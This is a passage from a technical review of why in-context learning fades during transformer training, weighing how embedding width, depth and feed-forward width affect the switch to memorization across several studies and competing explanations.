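If a wider feed-forward part memorizes faster, c₁ falls sooner and ICL has less time to form. If ICL still forms, c₃ falls sooner and ICL fades earlier. If the extra width doesn't change the speed of memorization, nothing else in the model changes, and the crossover comes at the same step. The kinetic account therefore allows an unchanged schedule but does not require one.

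This makes the account hard to refute by varying width alone. Making a definite prediction would require measuring memorization speed separately at each width, as in the measurement that produced the exponent 0.7. The result may also depend on the parametrization (the rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates as a network grows), which affects how fast each part learns.

### A price on complexity

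In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treated training as a process that weighs evidence for two fixed solutions, without making assumptions about circuits. They trained transformers on three tasks: predicting draws from an urn of colored balls, linear regression, and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task. Each training set contained D different urns, regression functions or item-label pairs. The memorizing solution relies on those D cases, and the generalizing solution allows for any case from the wider family they came from.

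The logarithm of the odds in favor of the memorizing solution is

η(N, D) = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

N is the amount of training. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is on the training data. ΔK(D)^β is the extra complexity of the memorizing solution. To estimate it, the researchers compressed the code for each solution, together with any stored tables, using four compression programs, and kept the smallest file for each. They raised each file size to the power β, took the difference and multiplied it by a constant.

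The other constants come from fitting the formula to the trained networks. The exponent α accounts for a network making less use of its data than an ideal learner would. If α is 0.5, four times as much training counts as only twice as much evidence.

Early in training the evidence is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. As N grows, the lower loss of the memorizing solution outweighs its complexity. The crossover comes when η = 0, which gives

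N*(D) = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ·ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, the outer exponent is 2. If the complexity term is 100 and γ·ΔL is 1, the crossover comes at 10,000 steps. Halving the complexity term brings it forward to 2,500 steps. More cases make the memorizing solution more complex and shrink its advantage in loss, so the crossover time grows faster than linearly with D.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that the formula fit very well across 72 combinations of task and settings, each with 11 training runs, with only three constants fitted per combination. On linear regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. On the urn task, the average rank correlation was 0.97. They held out a fifth of the conditions when fitting, so the close fit is not just overfitting.

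The complexity measure is the weakest part. In three settings of the item-label task, the compressed files for the two solutions were about the same size, although memorizing a few items was clearly easier for the networks than copying from the context. To get a good fit there, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing solution's code by five. The networks also often stalled partway toward memorization when the learning rate was constant. Lowering the rate during training helped, but in one case the benefit disappeared when the initial warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500.

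This theory has no separate term for network size. The compressed files are the same for a small network and a large one, so size can matter only through the fitted constants. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smaller β to networks with wider feed-forward layers, and even a small change in β has a large effect. Suppose the memorizing solution compresses to 10,000 bits and the generalizing one to 1,000. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the complexity term by about 65%, and with α = 0.5 the crossover then comes in about an eighth of the time. The theory doesn't explain why β should fall with width. It only describes the observed effect as a smaller penalty on complexity.

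Turnbull and Simon derive the same order, simple first and complex later, without weighing two solutions against each other. For in-context linear regression, they showed that the generalizing solution is approximately the memorizing solution with every term above the third degree removed. A learner that picks up low-degree terms first will therefore pass through the generalizing solution and leave it as it adds the higher-degree terms.

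This was tested in 12-layer transformers trained on 256 regression tasks. The higher-degree terms depend on how far the set of training tasks departs from a bell curve. When the tasks were chosen so that their kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) exactly matched a bell curve's, the networks generalized for the entire run. With 0.3 times the usual deviation, memorization started later than normal. The number of tasks and the network were the same throughout, so the crossover time can't depend on them alone.

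Turnbull and Simon derived their theory for kernel machines, which learn by combining fixed features. Very wide networks train in much the same way if their initial weights have a suitable scale, and the theory has no term for width. The theory therefore suggests that the crossover time stops depending on width once a network is wide enough, though Turnbull and Simon didn't test this.

Enlarging the feed-forward layers does little to distinguish the complexity account from the limited-memorization account, because both can predict an earlier crossover. Their predictions differ for very diverse data. On the limited-memorization account, the network never memorizes if there are too many tasks, with a threshold such as the 7,000 that Gibson and colleagues estimated. The complexity account's formula for N*(D) predicts that the crossover always comes eventually, as long as memorizing gives a lower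 loss. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula by training networks on 512 urns for 10 million steps, and the last two crossovers came later than it predicted. The delay could be an early sign of a storage limit, but Wurgaft and colleagues attribute it to the learning-rate schedule.

Widening only the embedding separates the accounts more clearly, because only the shared-space account directly predicts a later crossover. The table gives each account's prediction when one part of the model grows and the data, learning rate and weight decay stay the same.

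| Account | What sets the crossover time | Wider embedding | Wider feed-forward layers | More layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-space | Crowding in the residual stream | Later | No change | No change, or earlier because more layers share the stream |
| Limited-memorization | Whether the network can store all the training pairs | Earlier if storage was short, otherwise no change | Earlier if storage was short, otherwise no change | Earlier if storage was short, otherwise no change |
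| Kinetic | How fast the network memorizes compared with how fast it learns ICL | No change unless learning speeds change | Earlier if memorization speeds up, otherwise no change | No change unless learning speeds change |
| Norm-based | Learning rate times weight decay | No change | No change | No change |
| Complexity, as in Wurgaft and colleagues | Extra complexity of memorizing against its gain in loss | Earlier if the price on complexity falls | Earlier, because the fitted price falls | Earlier if the price on complexity falls |
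| Complexity, as in Turnbull and Simon | How soon the network learns high-degree terms | No change once the network is wide enough | No change once the network is wide enough | No prediction |

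## Do models with wider embeddings keep in-context learning longer?

Singh and colleagues first tested embedding width in 2023. They trained 12-layer transformers of several widths, 64 being the default, on sequences that either in-context or in-weights learning can solve. Wider networks peaked higher on the in-context learning test and then declined more gradually. The shared-space account predicts this, while rival accounts need extra assumptions to explain it.

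In-context learning still faded, but the researchers write that a wider embedding delays the fading, at least at the widths they tried. They describe a penalty on large weights as the most robust way to make in-context learning last.

The evidence is two runs per width. The two runs were always qualitatively similar, and a trend across several widths is less likely to arise by chance than a gap between one pair of curves. But the error bands in the plots show the standard deviation of two runs, which depends only on the gap between them. The researchers also didn't fit a formula to the trend, so there is no rule for how much longer in-context learning lasts when the width doubles.

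They report no change to the default 12 layers and 8 heads, so each head presumably grew wider with the embedding. The feed-forward layers normally do too.

The learning-rate schedule also affects how gentle a decline looks. The rate climbed to 0.0003 over the first 4,000 steps and then fell with the square root of the step number, to about 0.000019 at 1 million steps and 0.000006 at 10 million, so a step at 10 million moves the weights roughly a third as far as a step at 1 million. If a wider network reaches its peak later, its decline will look gentler for that reason alone. The schedule doesn't explain the higher peaks as easily.

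### Training on one strategy at a time

A wider embedding might make a network better at ICL whether or not another strategy competes with it. To check, Singh and colleagues trained networks of different widths on data that only one strategy can solve. They used the format of the ICL test for the ICL-only sequences and the format of the IWL test for the IWL-only sequences.

| Training data | Test | Effect of a wider embedding |
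|---|---|---|
| Either strategy works | ICL | Higher peak, gentler decline |
| Either strategy works | IWL | Higher accuracy |
| Only ICL works | ICL | No consistent effect |
| Only IWL works | IWL | Higher accuracy |

Extra width didn't consistently improve in-context learning on its own, so they concluded that it probably helps in the normal setting by reducing competition between in-context and in-weights learning.

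This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on how well the ICL-only run rules out the alternative. One weakness is that the ICL-only task is easier than ICL in normal training. The network only has to copy a label of 0 or 1, which is one bit of information, while in normal training it has to copy one of 1,600 labels, which is almost 11 bits. A wider stream could therefore help in normal training but make no difference on the ICL-only task. Also, if networks at the default width already solve the two-label task almost perfectly, extra width can barely improve their performance.

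Accuracy may also be the wrong measure to compare, because two networks that both score 100% can still differ in loss. A small difference in loss is the usual explanation for why another mechanism eventually replaces ICL, so a wider embedding could prolong ICL by narrowing that difference without changing ICL's accuracy.

Wider embeddings could plausibly make ICL last longer without weakening the competition. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, suggests that ICL is at a disadvantage because it has to match any of a character's 20 drawings to any other, while IWL only has to map the 20 drawings to one label. Wider embeddings might make that matching more precise by giving each token more numbers. In the toy loss from 2025, this would lower μ₁, the long-run advantage of the mechanism that replaces ICL, and leave α, the strength of the competition,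 unchanged.

Another problem is that the 2025 experiments found a stall in ICL-only training, where the replacement can't help build the shared second layer. The ICL-only run may mostly measure how long a network takes to get past that stall. If a wider embedding helps the replacement build that layer, it could benefit ICL in normal training but not in ICL-only training. However, this would explain a higher peak better than a slower decline.

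### A stronger rival should have won sooner

Extra width helped IWL in both kinds of training, but ICL also lasted longer. If the two strategies competed only on how quickly they reduced the loss, faster IWL should have ended ICL sooner.

Singh and colleagues later tested the effect of giving the replacement a head start, so the prediction doesn't depend on any particular mathematical model. They first trained their two-layer network only on sequences that the replacement could solve and ICL could not, then continued training on the normal data from various checkpoints of that run. ICL rose briefly from early checkpoints before the replacement took over again, but it never appeared from late ones. A wider network in which the replacement forms faster should behave like one of the later checkpoints, with a weaker and shorter period of ICL.

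This argument has a gap because the width experiment measured IWL accuracy, and a higher score could mean either that wider networks learn faster or that they can eventually learn more. But IWL accuracy rises slowly throughout normal training, so a higher score at a given step probably means that the network learned faster.

The number of characters complicates the comparison. When Singh and colleagues raised it from 1,600 to 12,800 in their 2023 experiments, the ICL peak got higher and the decline gentler, as they did with extra width. With 32 sequences per step, each character is the query about 20,000 times per million steps when there are 1,600 characters, but only 2,500 times when there are 12,800. The network gets less practice on each character, memorizes more slowly, and keeps ICL longer, as a race between memorization and ICL would predict.

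ICL also peaked higher and declined more slowly on a dataset of 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each than on one of 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each, though both had 256,000 drawings in total. This fits the same explanation, since the network gets less practice on each label in the first dataset.

A simple crowding account wrongly predicts that ICL will disappear sooner with more characters, because eight times as many stored pairs have to share the same 64 numbers. It correctly predicts the effect of more width, while the race account correctly predicts only the effect of more characters. Perhaps both processes operate, and slower memorization outweighs the extra crowding when the number of characters grows. The width experiment can't show this because it doesn't measure memorization speed and crowding separately.

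The kinetic account could explain the result if ICL were stronger in wider networks. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memorization speed is proportional to e^(−w), where w is the strength of ICL. If a wider network memorized twice as fast for a given w, an increase in w of ln 2, or about 0.7, would cancel the gain. The higher ICL peaks in wider networks suggest that w may have been larger. But the model doesn't make w depend on embedding width, and it keeps ICL forever when there is no weight penalty, which the default 2023 runs did not use. The account would therefore need at least two additions to fit.

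Strategies can also interfere with each other when the model has ample capacity. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyzes a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, with one head and an embedding width of 128. The network has to predict the second token of a pair from the sequence. Learning concentrates on four directions in the weights, three of which together produce ICL while the fourth produces IWL. In this task IWL forms first, and the gradient that drives ICL then shrinks by a factor that depends on the data.

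When the researchers let training change only the strengths along those four directions, the abilities emerged in much the same way. Four strengths are too few to fill a 128-dimensional stream, so the slowdown must come largely from the loss that the strategies share. Control runs with only one strategy available can't detect this kind of interference at any width. The suppression factor has no term for width, so it doesn't explain why ICL lasted longer in wider networks, but it does mean that competition could weaken without the stream becoming less crowded.

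### Penalizing one part of the network

The 2023 paper provides a second piece of evidence for competition. Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to only one part of the network at a time, either the attention layers, the feed-forward layers, or the image encoder. They tried decay strengths of 0.00001 and 0.0001 and plotted about 16 million steps.

ICL still faded with weight decay on the attention layers only, but it faded less with decay on the feed-forward layers or on the encoder. The researchers note that earlier work had located stored information in the feed-forward layers. Penalizing those layers makes memorization harder, so they took the result as further evidence that ICL normally fades because IWL competes with it.

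The experiment supports the claim that weakening the network's ability to store labels causes ICL to last longer, which the width comparison can't establish. But it provides little evidence about where the conflict happens, because the residual stream had the same width in every run. Any account in which memorization drives out ICL predicts the same outcome. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, for example, slower memorization keeps c₃ high, which keeps ICL strong. The attention-only result also agrees with their finding that stronger decay on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner in their network.

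The effect of penalizing the encoder is harder to explain. ICL needs the encoder to recognize that two drawings show the same character, and IWL needs it to recognize which character that is. If all the stored labels were in the feed-forward layers, a penalty on the encoder should hurt both strategies about equally. The encoder may do part of the memorizing, by learning to represent all 20 drawings of a character in a way that makes the label easy to read off. ICL needs less from the encoder, because similar drawings only have to end up closer to each other than to the distractors.

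Sixteen million steps is only a third of a full run, so a penalty that seems to prevent fading might only delay it.

Another result from the same experiments is a bigger problem for the idea that IWL replaces ICL. Raising the strength of a penalty on the whole network above 0.0001 made ICL transient again, but IWL accuracy never rose above zero. Either ICL can fade without another strategy replacing it, or the IWL test failed to detect the strategy that did.

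### The replacement barely registers on the IWL test

The 2025 experiments favor the second explanation, at least for the two-layer network. CIWL took over in that network, and it needs the right label in the context, so it scores close to chance on the IWL test. The 12-layer networks of 2023 may not have ended up with exactly the same strategy, but scores in the shorter 2023 runs also rose sooner when the context contained the right label.

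This changes what the control runs measured. The IWL-only run trained networks to pick one of 1,600 labels with no help from the context. In normal training the context contains only four different labels, so CIWL's choice is worth at most 2 bits instead of almost 11. A wider embedding should help with the harder choice, because the final vector has to keep 1,600 possible answers apart. The 2023 experiments don't show whether it also helps CIWL, and neither does the rise in IWL scores with width during normal training.

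If extra width speeds up pure recall but does little for CIWL, the race argument loses its main premise. There is then no reason to expect ICL to fade sooner in wider networks, and the kinetic account remains viable. The researchers' argument is also weaker, because it relies on comparing ICL with a strategy that may have played only a small part in replacing it. Their conclusion could still be right. Some mechanism must explain the higher peaks and slower declines, and interference between ICL and CIWL remains a candidate. But if they compete for the roles of first-layer heads, widening the residual stream doesn't obviously reduce that interference.

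The peak height and decay slope on the ICL test also don't establish when a network switched strategies, because it can keep passing the test after it has mostly switched to stored labels on training data. The flipped-label test would establish this, but in 2023 Singh and colleagues used it only in their shorter runs, which varied the number of characters and not the width. Wider networks could therefore have switched no later than narrow ones and only kept more of the ICL they no longer used, though this is unlikely.

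A more informative control would train networks of several widths on sequences that only CIWL can solve. Singh and colleagues built such a dataset in 2025 but trained on it with an embedding width of 64. If wider networks learned CIWL no faster, a race between ICL and CIWL could easily explain why ICL fades more slowly in them. If they learned it much faster and ICL still lasted longer, the case for reduced interference would be considerably stronger.

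Their small network also showed a direct sign of interference that could be used as a measurement. The loss on the CIWL test briefly rose just as ICL became strong. The toy loss produces a similar bump, and the researchers suspect that ICL's growth temporarily pushes CIWL back, though they say they don't fully understand the bump. On the shared-space account, the bump should shrink as the embedding gets wider. If it stayed the same size, the two strategies would probably be competing over something other than space in the stream.

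### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the embedding-width experiment on the image-label task since 2023. Singh restates the original result and interpretation unchanged in his 2025 thesis. He lists later studies that reproduced the fading of ICL in other settings, including modular arithmetic and natural language, but doesn't describe any of them as a test of width.

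Several later experiments come close without varying the right quantity:

- The networks of Kapl and colleagues all had the same width, because the researchers were studying the number of layers and the reuse of layers.
- Chen and colleagues enlarged the output of the image encoder but not the residual stream.
- Singh and colleagues reran the 12-layer setup in 2025 to test identical drawings. In the ordinary version ICL was fading so slowly that it hadn't disappeared by the end of the run, but they didn't compare widths.

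*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the fading on a different task, sequence prediction, where the network can either infer the transition probabilities from the context or retrieve stored ones. The paper's explanation is that a solution that fits the training data better, but may be more complex, slowly comes to dominate one that works on new data. It also discusses how model size affects ICL on that task. Even a clear effect of size there wouldn't replicate the 2023 result, because the competing solutions are different.

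How long ICL lasts can also vary a lot at a fixed width. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), transformers trained on tasks that ICL and IWL can both solve completely had not entirely lost ICL after millions of steps. The paper proposes that fading depends on how difficult the task is for each strategy, and that ICL should be transient when it ends up performing worse than IWL. Even a network with a narrow embedding could then keep ICL for a very long time if the two strategies end up performing almost equally well. Repeating the 2023 experiment on an easier or harder task might therefore show a much larger or smaller effect of width. The original experiment used only one task and two runs per width, which is too little to tell how general the trend is.

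## Do deeper models keep in-context learning longer?

In the same 2023 experiments that varied embedding width, Singh and colleagues also varied the number of layers. ICL faded at every depth they tried, and about equally steeply. Depth had no consistent effect on when ICL peaked or how high, and the 18-layer network had a lower peak than the default 12-layer one. The researchers concluded that adding layers alone is unlikely to make ICL last.

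If extra weights of any kind preserved ICL, the deeper networks should have kept it somewhat longer. But going from 12 to 18 layers raises the number of weights in the layers by only half, whereas doubling the embedding width normally quadruples it. There were also only two runs per depth.

The lack of change with depth fits the shared-space account, because extra layers don't widen the residual stream. It is also consistent with the limited-memorization and norm-based accounts.

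The lower peak at 18 layers may be a side effect of the learning rate, since the researchers used one schedule for all their networks. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, where they trained transformers to learn which entity in one group corresponds to which in another. Deeper networks could do worse than shallow ones at a fixed learning rate, but they also reached high accuracy when Minegishi, Feng and colleagues tried several rates.

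### Modular arithmetic with two, four and six layers

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found a much clearer effect of depth on a different task. The numbers run from 0 to 28 and wrap around, so 28 + 3 is 2. Each task is a rule of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

with its own a and b, which makes 29 × 29 = 841 possible tasks. A sequence contains 32 examples (x, y, z) of one task, and the network has to predict each z from the examples before it. It never sees a and b.

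He et al. train the network on some of the tasks and test it on others. The network can solve a training task by recognizing it from a stored list, but for a new task it has to work out the rule from the examples. They call both of these in-context learning (ICL), since both use the examples. Here, the network can lose the ability to solve new tasks and choose from the stored list instead.

They trained networks with two, four and six layers for 200,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. All the networks had an embedding width of 512, with 4 attention heads and 2,048 feed-forward units per layer. Only the number of layers differed, except that some feed-forward weights started at smaller values in deeper networks, a common way to keep training stable. The table shows the results for 256 training tasks.

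| Layers | Weights in the layers | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 million | Poor at the end of training |
| 4 | 12.6 million | Still good at the end of training in the main comparison |
| 6 | 18.9 million | Rose, then fell |

With 512 training tasks, the six-layer network also kept its ability to solve new ones.

The researchers attribute the fading to excess capacity. This explanation applies the limited-memorization account to depth, in that the six-layer network has room to memorize the training tasks and eventually does so. They think the four-layer network balances the two solutions better.

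Their best evidence is how the loss on new tasks changes as the network sees more examples. After one example, about 9 of the 256 training tasks still fit. A network that relies on its stored list then tends to predict as if one of them were correct, which is usually wrong on a new task, so its loss jumps. A network that works from the examples alone shouldn't do this. At the end of training, the jump was largest in the six-layer network and smaller in shallower networks. With 512 training tasks, it didn't appear at any depth. The graded pattern is better evidence than the rise and fall of a single curve because it involves all three depths.

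### Is it really a shortage of room?

The two-layer result is weak evidence that shallow networks keep ICL. With 256 training tasks, the two-layer network could not solve new tasks at the end of training, so it had little ICL ability to lose. When it did generalize, it learned a weaker method than the four-layer network did.

That weaker method is ratio matching. If the context shows that (2, 3) gives 10, then (4, 6) must give 20, because both inputs have doubled. This works only if the query is a multiple of some earlier example. With 31 random examples in the context, about 65% of queries meet this condition, so even a perfect ratio matcher would fail on the rest.

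The four-layer network also learned to combine examples. If (1, 0) gives 5 and (0, 1) gives 7, then (2, 3) gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, which wraps around to 2. This method can solve nearly every query after a few examples. He and colleagues found signs of it in the four-layer network once the context held around ten examples, but the two-layer network still used only ratio matching. Comparing how long the two networks keep "the general solution" therefore means comparing two different solutions.

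The difference between four and six layers is also less sharp than the main comparison suggests. In their appendix, the researchers show that ICL can be transient in four-layer networks too, and that it stops being transient with more training tasks or more training inputs per task. Depth may therefore shift the conditions under which ICL fades.

Raw storage can't explain the difference either. Each task consists of two numbers from 0 to 28, so a list of 256 tasks takes up about 2,500 bits. Storing the answer to every training input separately for every task would take about 630,000 bits, with 60% of the inputs in the training set, as in these runs. The two-layer network could hold about 3 million bits at half a bit per weight, the low end of the rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Strong weight decay probably lowered this figure, but the gap is large. If capacity matters here, it is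 more likely the capacity to compute, because a network that uses its stored list has to check the context against many candidate tasks, and extra layers may make this easier.

The runs may also be too short to show whether ICL lasts. The complexity account predicts that the crossover time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If it grows with the square, and the six-layer network switches after 100,000 steps with 256 tasks, the network would switch after 400,000 steps with 512 tasks. That is twice the length of the run, so ICL would look permanent. A four-layer network that memorizes more slowly could likewise look stable at 200,000 steps and still lose ICL later. The learning rate also fell to a tenth of its maximum by the end, which makes a late switch even harder to see.

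The clear rise and fall appeared at only one level of task diversity, 256 tasks, so these runs do not provide a curve of crossover time against depth. The researchers averaged the training curves over three random starts, but each test on new tasks used only 16 sequences. They also tuned the learning rate and weight decay on two-layer networks and reused those values for deeper ones. They report that these values worked well at other depths, but the best settings for six layers could have changed the timing of the rise and fall.

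The experiment shows that weight decay doesn't always protect ICL. ICL faded in the six-layer network despite weight decay of strength 2.0 on nearly all the weights, whereas a penalty on the whole network had helped to preserve it in the 2023 image-label experiments. At the maximum learning rate of 0.00015, decay alone would shrink a weight to 37% of its value in about 3,300 steps, a small part of the run. This time is the same at every depth, so it can't explain why the networks differed.

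The other accounts can explain the six-layer result about as well as the limited-memorization account does. If six layers memorize faster than four, the kinetic account predicts an earlier switch. The shared-space account also allows an earlier switch, because 12,288 feed-forward units write to the 512-number stream in the six-layer network, compared with 8,192 in the four-layer network. Separating these explanations would require measuring how fast networks of each depth memorize when ICL can't help them.

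### Why did ICL fade faster in the two-layer network?

In 2025, Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer and a 12-layer network on image-label sequences and remarked that ICL took much longer to fade in the 12-layer one. Both networks had an embedding width of 64, 8 heads per layer and 32 sequences per training step. But the 12-layer network followed the 2023 setup, which differs in many ways besides depth, so the slower fading may not be due to depth.

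| | Two-layer setup | 12-layer setup |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | None | One in every transformer layer |
| Characters | 12,800 | 1,600 by default |
| Pairs in each sequence | 2, one with the query's character | 8, three with the query's character |
| Image encoder | Pretrained | Trained along with the transformer |
| Position information | Learned | Fixed |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | Rises to 0.0003, then falls |

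Some of these differences should make ICL fade more slowly in the two-layer network. More characters slowed the decline in the 2023 experiments, and this network was trained on eight times as many. Other differences should make ICL fade sooner. A sequence with three drawings of the query's character offers three possible close matches, so ICL's answers should be more certain and its disadvantage against stored pairs smaller. The pretrained encoder may also speed up ICL's rise and decline. Both happened sooner in 2023 when the researchers used fixed word representations instead of images, although those datasets were also smaller.

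The learning rate is unlikely to explain the slower fading. The two-layer network finished its transition after about 625,000 steps, and the learning rates of those steps add up to about 6. In the 12-layer setup, the sum is already about 36 after 1 million steps. This sum only roughly measures how far the weights can move, but the larger network had far more opportunity to change and still hadn't finished switching.

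The 2023 depth experiment is a better guide because it changed the number of layers and kept the task the same. The slopes were similar at all depths, so the difference between the two setups probably comes mostly from the other factors in the table. The comparison could still reflect an effect that occurs only in very shallow networks.

### Does depth change which solution wins?

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied where networks switch from a specialized solution to a general one. They used linear regression tasks, each defined by a list of 10 coefficients. The network has to predict an output from an input after seeing examples of the same task. The tasks lie on the surface of a sphere, and they trained each network only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed point. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere,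 and 180° covers all of it.

Networks trained on angles below about 120° did well on new tasks from the same region but failed outside it. Those trained on larger angles did about equally well everywhere, including in the part of the sphere left out of training. Goddard and colleagues then compared networks with two, three and ten layers, with an embedding width of 128 and 2,048 training tasks. The change between the two behaviours stayed at about 120° at all three depths.

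If spare capacity pushed networks toward specialized solutions, the ten-layer network should have needed a wider range of tasks than the two-layer network before it generalized. Both had the same threshold, even though the ten-layer network has five times as many weights in its layers, which is evidence against a strong effect of depth. The researchers could still have missed a small shift if they trained these networks at the same 15° intervals as in their main experiment.

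The specialized solution works for unseen tasks from the training region, however, so it isn't memorization in the usual sense. The network has to learn what kind of task to expect, which doesn't require storing individual tasks. The researchers found a boundary between memorizing and generalizing when they varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048, but all of those networks had ten layers, so it is unclear whether depth moves that boundary.

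They also measured each network only at the end of 58,000 steps, by which point they judged that training had converged. The results therefore show which solution a network ends up with under a fixed training schedule. They can't rule out that deeper networks lose the general solution sooner in much longer runs.

### What extra layers make possible

Adding depth increases a network's capacity, but it also changes which circuits the network can build. The one-layer network that Singh and colleagues trained in 2025 learned CIWL about as well as the two-layer network did, but without a second layer it never learned ICL, so it had no ICL to lose.

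To make up for its missing second layer on long sequences, a one-layer transformer would need much more width, more heads or higher precision, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that came after it. With one layer, the product of the number of heads, the embedding width and the bits of precision per number must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length.

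The proof uses a sequence of alternating markers and bits, where one special marker shows which bit to return. In a one-layer network, an attention head adds up contributions that each depend on a single token and its position, so the contributions of the bits don't depend on where the special marker is. Together they form a summary of roughly h × m × p bits, which has to preserve every bit in the sequence because any of them might be the right answer. A two-layer network avoids this because its first layer can attach each marker to its bit before the second layer searches.

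This limit doesn't strictly apply to the 2025 network, whose sequences contain only two pairs and a query. One layer could in principle solve that task by elimination. One head would copy the second label unless the query matches the first image, and another would copy the first label unless the query matches the second image. The network evidently didn't learn this solution.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for copying, even when the network has to match any fixed number of preceding symbols. Earlier work had shown this for three layers with one head each. The two-layer result helps explain why going from one layer to two matters so much on the image-label task, while going from 12 to 18 does little. A 12-layer network already has 66 pairs of layers in which an earlier head could feed a later one, and an 18-layer network has 153. Modular arithmetic requires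 more than copying, which is probably why going from two to four layers mattered there.

Extra layers might also help ICL form earlier. Singh and colleagues found that their two-layer network acquired ICL only if it could learn its own position information, whereas larger networks could acquire it with fixed position information. They suspect that fixed position information makes it hard for the first layer to learn to attend to the previous token. Forming early matters because ICL does not appear once CIWL is fully established. But an earlier start doesn't by itself make the later decline gentler, and the 2023 depth experiment showed no clear trend in when ICL peaked.

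In-context learning can fade in a shallow network if the general solution is simple enough. Wurgaft and colleagues found fading in a one-layer transformer on their urn task, where the network never forms induction heads and only has to estimate the mix of colors from the balls it has seen. Minegishi and colleagues' one-layer network learned to infer correspondences between entities and later lost that ability in one setting with 1,000 kinds of relation, even without weight decay.

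Turnbull and Simon found the same sequence in kernel machines, which can't build circuits. In one example with 16 training tasks, as the number of training sequences grew, the kernel machine first learned the average task, then came close to the general solution, and finally moved toward memorizing the training tasks. The error on the training tasks fell throughout, while the error on new tasks fell and then rose. Their experiments went up to 50,000 sequences, and the theory matched them closely and extends the curve to 10^12.

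## Do wider feed-forward layers speed up the switch to memorization?

Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward layers made the switch to memorization happen earlier. They kept the residual stream at 64 dimensions and used one attention head per layer, so only the feed-forward layers grew. Neither the shared-space account nor the norm-based account predicts this earlier switch.

The feed-forward layers had 32, 256 or 512 hidden units, ranging from half the size of the stream to eight times its size. This 16-fold range in width only quadruples the number of weights per layer, because the number of attention weights stays the same. All networks trained for 100,000 steps at the same learning rate.

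Each of the 72 combinations of task and settings has its own map, which follows 11 networks, trained on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, through training. Each point on the map shows how close a network's predictions are to those of the two ideal solutions:

relative distance = ½ × (1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M))

Here h is the network, G is the generalizing solution, M is the memorizing one, and d is the distance between two sets of predictions. The relative distance is 0 when the network matches G and 1 when it matches M. If a network is 3 units from G and 1 unit from M, and G and M are 4 units apart, its relative distance is 0.75. The crossover is at 0.5.

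On these maps, networks with wider feed-forward layers had already switched to memorization at some levels of task diversity where narrower networks, after the same number of steps, were still generalizing.

### What the fitted penalty shows

The researchers fitted the three constants in the crossover formula separately for each map. The penalty on complexity, β, fell exponentially as width grew, though its values appear only in a plot. The constant γ sets how much the network learns from each step.

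All three constants are necessary. Without β, the formula penalizes complexity far too heavily, and without α, the predicted memorization comes much too early. But a good fit doesn't show that wider networks tolerate more complexity, because a change in learning speed can have nearly the same effect as a change in β.

The table below shows how similar they are. It extends the earlier made-up example, in which α is 0.5 and the generalizing solution compresses to 1,000 bits.

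| Compressed size of the memorizing solution | Crossover if β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | Crossover if γ triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 8 times earlier | 9 times earlier |
| 40,000 bits | 10 times earlier | 9 times earlier |
| 160,000 bits | 12 times earlier | 9 times earlier |

A lower β matters more when there is more to store, while faster learning speeds up every crossover by the same factor. The 11 levels of task diversity in each map help the fit distinguish these effects, but the difference between them is small compared with the overall shift. A wider layer can also learn more per step at the same learning rate, because more hidden units change at once. Wurgaft and colleagues report a trend with width only for β, so faster learning could account for part of what they found.

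Three widths are too few to establish the exponential shape. An exponential curve that levels off has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through almost any three falling points. If β kept falling toward zero as width grew, the complexity term would vanish and very wide networks would memorize from the start. If β leveled off, the crossover time would eventually stop depending on width, as Turnbull and Simon's theory suggests.

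Another of the researchers' findings suggests that their networks were limited mainly by training time, not storage. On linear regression, networks with 256 hidden units trained on 256 or 512 tasks still generalized well after 100,000 steps. Their predictions were moving closer to both the general and memorizing solutions, but faster toward the memorizing one. This contradicts an earlier claim that networks with enough task diversity only ever move toward the general solution. If these networks had run out of storage, their approach to the memorizing solution should have leveled off. It could still do so later.

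### Four strategies for predicting a sequence

Gibson and colleagues found that speed and storage both matter, but at different levels of task diversity. Their training data comes from Markov chains, random processes that each have ten states and a 10 × 10 table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They generated K such tables before training, then trained the network to predict every next state in sequences of up to 256 states. Each sequence comes from one of the K chains.

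The network has an embedding width of 64 and 256 hidden units in each of its two feed-forward layers. Its behavior almost always resembles one of four strategies:

| Strategy | What it takes from the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | Common states are likely to come next |
| 2-Gen | How often each state follows each other state | States that often followed the current state are likely to come next |
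| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Works out which training chain this is and uses its stored table |
| 2-Mem | How often each state follows each other state | Works out which training chain this is and uses its stored table |

For example, suppose the current state has occurred 20 times before, and state 3 followed it 8 times. 2-Gen then gives state 3 a probability of (8 + 1) / (20 + 10), or 30%. The added 1 and 10 keep unseen transitions from getting zero probability.

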